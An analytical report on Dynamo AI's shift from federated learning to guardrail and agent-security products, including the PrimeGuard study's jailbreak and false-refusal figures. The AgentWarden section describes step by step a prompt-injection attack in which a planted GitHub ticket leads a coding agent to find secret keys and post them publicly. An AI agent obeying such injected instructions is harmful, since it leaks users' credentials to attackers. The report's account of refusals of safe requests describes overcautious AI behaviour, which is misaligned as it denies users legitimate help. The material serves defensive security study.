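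DynamoFL and FEDML dropped federated learning from their names within months of each other, which could mean that the market for it was weak, but could equally mean that both were following the generative AI boom. FEDML said it introduced its new service because LLMs were growing in prominence and the chips that run them were scarce. It didn't mention poor sales of federated learning. A company with a healthy federated learning business might have done the same if generative AI looked much more profitable.

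Flower Labs is a counterexample, since it stayed with federated learning and still raised money. Its co-founder Nic Lane told the NZ Herald that training AI in large data centres takes "a huge amount of money" and shuts out charities, government departments and small companies. He proposed federated learning as an alternative. However, the groups he mentioned are very different from the Fortune 500 firms that DynamoFL was courting.

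The market for federated learning remained uncertain long after the renaming. Bernd Beckert of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (ISI) discussed it at a federated learning conference in Dubrovnik in October 2025. The summary of his talk, Fraunhofer ISI's *Is the future of AI really federated?* (2025), calls the technique promising but its market prospects "still unclear". This fits the idea that DynamoFL had found too few customers in 2023, but a judgement about the whole field two years later can't settle what happened at one company.

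Customers' new needs explain why the company added tests and guardrails, but they don't fully explain why federated learning became so inconspicuous, since Dynamo AI could have kept it as a separate product, as TensorOpera did. A small market for federated learning would explain that better. Both explanations are probably partly true, in that generative AI offered more customers and federated learning didn't bring in enough to stay prominent.

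Sales figures would show how much each mattered, but the company has not published revenue or customer numbers by product. Neither the announcement nor Woods's case study says how many federated learning pilots became paid contracts, and no known interview with either founder addresses the question. Woods names three customers but doesn't say what they bought. Lenovo makes computers, Qualcomm designs chips and Aisin makes car parts, so they could plausibly have wanted the original product, which trained models on devices and in cars. If they bought it, federated learning was selling better than its place in the new catalogue suggests.

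## What has the company done under the new name?

Three months after the renaming, Dynamo AI published research on guardrails, the largest addition to its catalogue. *PrimeGuard* (Manczak, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) described a way to make a chatbot follow its owner's rules without retraining it. Mugunthan was one of the paper's four authors.

### PrimeGuard

The simplest way to restrict a chatbot is to list the forbidden subjects in its instructions. Manczak and colleagues found that this didn't reliably prevent forbidden answers and made the chatbot less helpful with harmless requests. They called this loss of helpfulness the "guardrail tax". PrimeGuard is meant to avoid it by using two copies of the same model. The main copy receives only instructions on what to do, and the guard copy receives the restrictions as well.

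1. The guard copy reads each request and sorts it as no violation, a potential violation or a direct violation of the rules. It also writes a short reason and a tip for handling the request.
2. If there is no violation, the main copy answers, with a tip that encourages it to be helpful.
3. If there is a direct violation, the main copy politely refuses.
4. If there is a potential violation, the guard copy examines the request again, together with its own first assessment, and writes the response itself.

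If a customer asks a bank's chatbot how criminals copy payment cards, the guard copy might flag the question as a potential violation, check it again, and explain how to spot a tampered cash machine without explaining how to tamper with one. The drawback is that every request needs at least two passes through a model.

The guard copy learns to sort requests from a few worked examples in its prompt. When the researchers removed these examples in a test on Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, the share of unsafe requests that got a safe response fell from 97.2 to 84.3 per cent.

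In the main test, GPT-4 judged responses to about 1,740 unsafe requests. On Mixtral-8x22B, a much larger model, PrimeGuard raised the share of safe responses from 60.8 to 97.0 per cent. Average helpfulness on harmless requests also rose, from 4.17 to 4.29 out of 5. The researchers then used an automated attacker that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. They also counted how often each model refused safe requests that only looked dangerous. They compared PrimeGuard with Intention-Analysis, an earlier method that also needs no retraining.

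| Model | Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | Original training only | 100% | 0.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Intention-Analysis | 68% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | PrimeGuard | 8% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Original training only | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Intention-Analysis | 40% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | PrimeGuard | 38% | 10.4% |

The improvement on Mixtral-8x22B is large. On Mistral-7B, PrimeGuard was hardly better than the earlier method at stopping attacks. The attacker started from 50 harmful requests, so the difference between 40 and 38 per cent is a single request. PrimeGuard also refused more safe requests than the earlier method did. On Phi-3-mini, the smallest model in the study, it raised false refusals from 12 to 20 per cent. Manczak and colleagues acknowledged that small models needed more work.

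These 2024 results come from the company's own researchers, who tested models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The researchers also used the same 15-category safety policy to write the guard copy's examples and assemble the unsafe requests. A bank with its own rules, for instance about investment advice, could get quite different results. It is unclear whether PrimeGuard ever became part of DynamoGuard.

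### More guardrails for banks

In 2025 the company was still selling mainly to financial firms. Dynamo AI's *Resources* page lists a partnership with Itochu Techno-Solutions, a Japanese IT services company, dated 29 April 2025. Its stated purpose was to strengthen the "Compliance and Reliability" of generative AI at financial institutions. Around the same time, Dynamo AI's head of AI compliance strategy was writing monthly round-ups of new regulation. The only account of the partnership on record is Dynamo AI's, and it is unclear whether Itochu resells the software, installs it or only recommends it.

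On 3 June the company introduced a version of DynamoGuard that runs on the user's own device, so a guardrail can check a prompt without sending it to an outside server. The company called it "The Most Secure Generative AI Solution", which is a slogan rather than a test result. Intel was promoting device-level guardrails with Dynamo AI in 2026, which is some support from a partner.

On-device guardrails would appeal to the kind of customer that once wanted federated learning, because both keep sensitive data where it is. They also fit what Mugunthan promised in April 2024, which was better ways to run models privately on customers' devices. But unlike federated learning, they don't help several data holders train a model together.

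Lau made the company's fullest pitch to banks on 18 September 2025, when he testified to a House subcommittee about AI in finance. PYMNTS covered his testimony in *House Hearing Spotlights Banking's AI Promise and Pitfalls*. In its summary, Dynamo AI (2025) said he argued that for nearly every AI project that succeeds, another never reaches production. He blamed the difficulty of managing risk in a regulated business rather than the technology. One would expect a seller of risk management software to argue this, though the company does see such projects first-hand.

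According to the same summary, the guardrails check more than a million user interactions a day for security problems and breaches of bank policy, a rare figure for how much customers use the products. That is about 12 a second, which would be substantial for a company of its size, but it could come from many banks or from one bank with a busy chatbot. By then, Lau was naming Lenovo and the credit-reporting company Experian as customers.

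Lau asked Congress to support regulatory sandboxes, in which financial firms try out AI under a regulator's supervision, and mentioned Dynamo AI's part in such programmes in Singapore. He also wanted Congress to encourage independent companies that evaluate AI and supply guardrails. Dynamo AI is one, so it would benefit directly.

### AgentWarden

Lau also told the subcommittee about the risks of AI agents, which are models that use software tools and take actions instead of only answering questions. Seven weeks later, *Introducing the First of Dynamo AgentWarden's Capabilities for Agentic AI Security* (Lin, 2025) announced a product for testing them. Lin is the company's vice-president of applied AI and co-wrote PrimeGuard.

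AgentWarden examines the tools an agent can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Lin's main example is an agent that helps engineers resolve customers' tickets on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code.

1. An attacker submits a ticket containing instructions for the agent, a technique called prompt injection.
2. The agent reads the ticket through GitHub's MCP server, which passes the instructions on.
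3. The agent follows them and looks up secret keys on the engineer's computer.
4. It posts the keys on GitHub, where the attacker can read them.

Each tool in this chain does its normal job, but the danger comes from combining untrusted content, private data and a way to send information out, which Lin calls the "Lethal Trifecta". AgentWarden labels each tool by which of the three it provides and ranks the combinations by severity. It also searches the agent's logs to measure how often the agent uses the risky combinations. Lin says customers get a report with recommended fixes within five minutes.

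Taking away any one of the three would stop this attack. If the agent can't write to GitHub, for example, it can't post the keys there. But an agent that resolves tickets may need all three, and then something has to check its actions as it takes them. AgentWarden couldn't do this at launch. Lin said "upcoming announcements" would cover custom guardrails and real-time monitoring.

Lin wrote that in September 2025 his team carried out the GitHub attack with the coding agent Cursor in less than two hours, after GitHub and Cursor had said the problem was fixed. If his account is right, customers had good reason to test their agents. His account is weaker evidence that AgentWarden works, because he gave no figures for how many risks it misses or how many of its warnings are false alarms.

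DynamoEval tests a model's answers, whereas AgentWarden tests the software around the model. A model that reveals nothing from its training data can still leak a secret key it has just found. The company began with leakage tests for LLMs in 2023 and added guardrails the next year. For agents, it again started with a test.

### Work for the US Army

On 12 December 2025, Dynamo AI (2025) announced a contract with the US Army under the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which American government agencies pay small firms to develop technology. Under the contract, the company will build evaluations and guardrails for the Army's uses of AI, with automated tests for data leaks, hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The company did not disclose the contract's value.

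The company gave the subject of the contract as "Scalable Tools for Automated AI Risk Management and Algorithmic Analysis". The same words appear among the needs listed in the U.S. Army's notice for a 2024 competition, *xTechScalable AI 2 offers cash prizes and contracts toward Project Linchpin*. Only winners of that competition could bid for the contracts that followed, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechScalable AI 2 Component-Specific Proposal Instructions* (2024). For a "Direct to Phase II" contract, the kind Dynamo AI announced, the limit was $2 million over 18 months, about an eighth of what the company raised in its 2023 Series A.

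Dynamo AI was very likely one of the winners, given the match in wording, though the Army's published account doesn't confirm it. In *xTech Scalable AI 2 Competition*, Comanse (2024) reported that there were 12 final winners from more than 200 applications, but she named only the first-place company, Protopia AI.

If Dynamo AI did enter, it was seeking defence work well before the December announcement. Entrants had to submit their first papers by 17 May 2024, a month after the renaming, so the company would have been preparing its bid while still introducing the new name to banks.

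The Army probably awarded the contract much later. On the U.S. House of Representatives form he signed on 17 September 2025, Lau answered "N/A" to a question about federal contracts related to the hearing. Either the Army hadn't awarded it yet, or he thought it was unrelated to a hearing on finance.

Dynamo AI promised the Army a "ready-to-deploy" toolkit at the end of the project. That may be optimistic. According to a summary of the Army's request by Sweetspot, a website about government contracts, companies build prototypes for soldiers to evaluate in Phase II, and further development and commercial sale come in Phase III.

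### Did the business change direction again?

Dynamo AI (2026) reported that Lau took part in a roundtable on AI and national security held by the House Committee on Homeland Security on 16 April 2026, exactly two years after the renaming, along with Meta, Cloudflare and Vannevar. In a statement published by the committee, a subcommittee chairman, Ogles, mentioned roundtables with leading AI laboratories and cybersecurity companies but didn't name the participants. Lau's attendance rests on the company's word, and it wouldn't show that the company had made a sale.

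The announcement is more useful as evidence of how the company now wanted to present itself. Lau argued for controls that work while an agent is acting, saying that "AI security cannot stop at model safety". In December the company had described its customers as "pioneers in financial services, insurance, and defense". It now offered evaluation, guardrails and monitoring for generative and "Agentic AI" to businesses and governments in "critical sectors".

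The April announcement doesn't mention compliance, which was in the headline of the company's summary of the September hearing. Some of this difference must be due to the audience, since one committee deals with banks and the other with national security. An undated Y Combinator page still carries the company's slogan "Compliant-Ready AI for the Enterprise", so the company may be promoting compliance less without having lost customers for it.

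In its defence work, the company appears to be selling existing tools to a new customer. DynamoEval already covered data leaks, hallucinations and security attacks in April 2024, and the Army is paying for versions adapted to its needs. Agents required a bigger change because the company had to start examining tools and permissions as well as models. But it was still selling tests and guardrails, quite possibly to the same banks as they moved from chatbots to agents. Adding agents was a smaller shift for the company than moving away from federated learning in 2023 and 2024.

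How far the shift has gone depends partly on whether the guardrails for agents are finished, which the April announcement leaves unclear. It describes the company as "focused on building" these controls, but also claims that leading Fortune 500 companies and public bodies, none of which it names, already rely on the company to secure agents "in real time".

### What became of federated learning?

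In September 2025, at least 17 months after the renaming, Lau still listed DynamoEnhance, the product that contained federated learning, among the company's three products. However, he now described all three as guardrail products. That is an odd label for a product designed to retrain and repair models, and it suggests that the company no longer saw training as a selling point.

Federated learning is also missing from the company's announcements about the House hearing, AgentWarden, the Army contract and the Homeland Security roundtable. Three of these omissions mean little, because federated learning wouldn't protect an agent from prompt injection or help the Army test for hallucinations.

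At the hearing, Lau warned that outside AI providers might take in a bank's data and leak it. He also wanted banks to keep control of their own models, data and infrastructure. In 2022 the company would have answered these concerns with federated learning, but in 2025 Lau recommended security evaluations, guardrails and monitoring.

There is no public sign of a new federated learning customer or release since the renaming, so nothing yet supports Mugunthan's promise to keep investing in the technology. This does not prove that the company withdrew it. The company may still supply federated training to customers who ask for it, or maintain it for those who bought it before 2024.

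### A small company in a market of takeovers

Dynamo AI still appears to be independent. There is no sign of a sale or a new funding round since 2023, though a private company needn't announce either. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Dynamo AI*, an undated page, lists it as active, with a team of 40 and vacancies in the United States and Europe. Woods gave the figure as 45 in 2024. These numbers are too imprecise to show that the company shrank, but they suggest that the new products did not make it much bigger.

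Larger companies have been buying Dynamo AI's competitors. In August 2026 the software company Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance tools to its development platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). A month later Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI, according to Stanciuc's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (2026).

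Two purchases are too few to establish a trend, but they show another way a guardrail business can develop. A company like Harvey can build the checks into its own product, and its customers may then see less need to buy them separately. Dynamo AI's best response is Lau's argument to Congress that the company testing an AI system should be independent of the company selling it.
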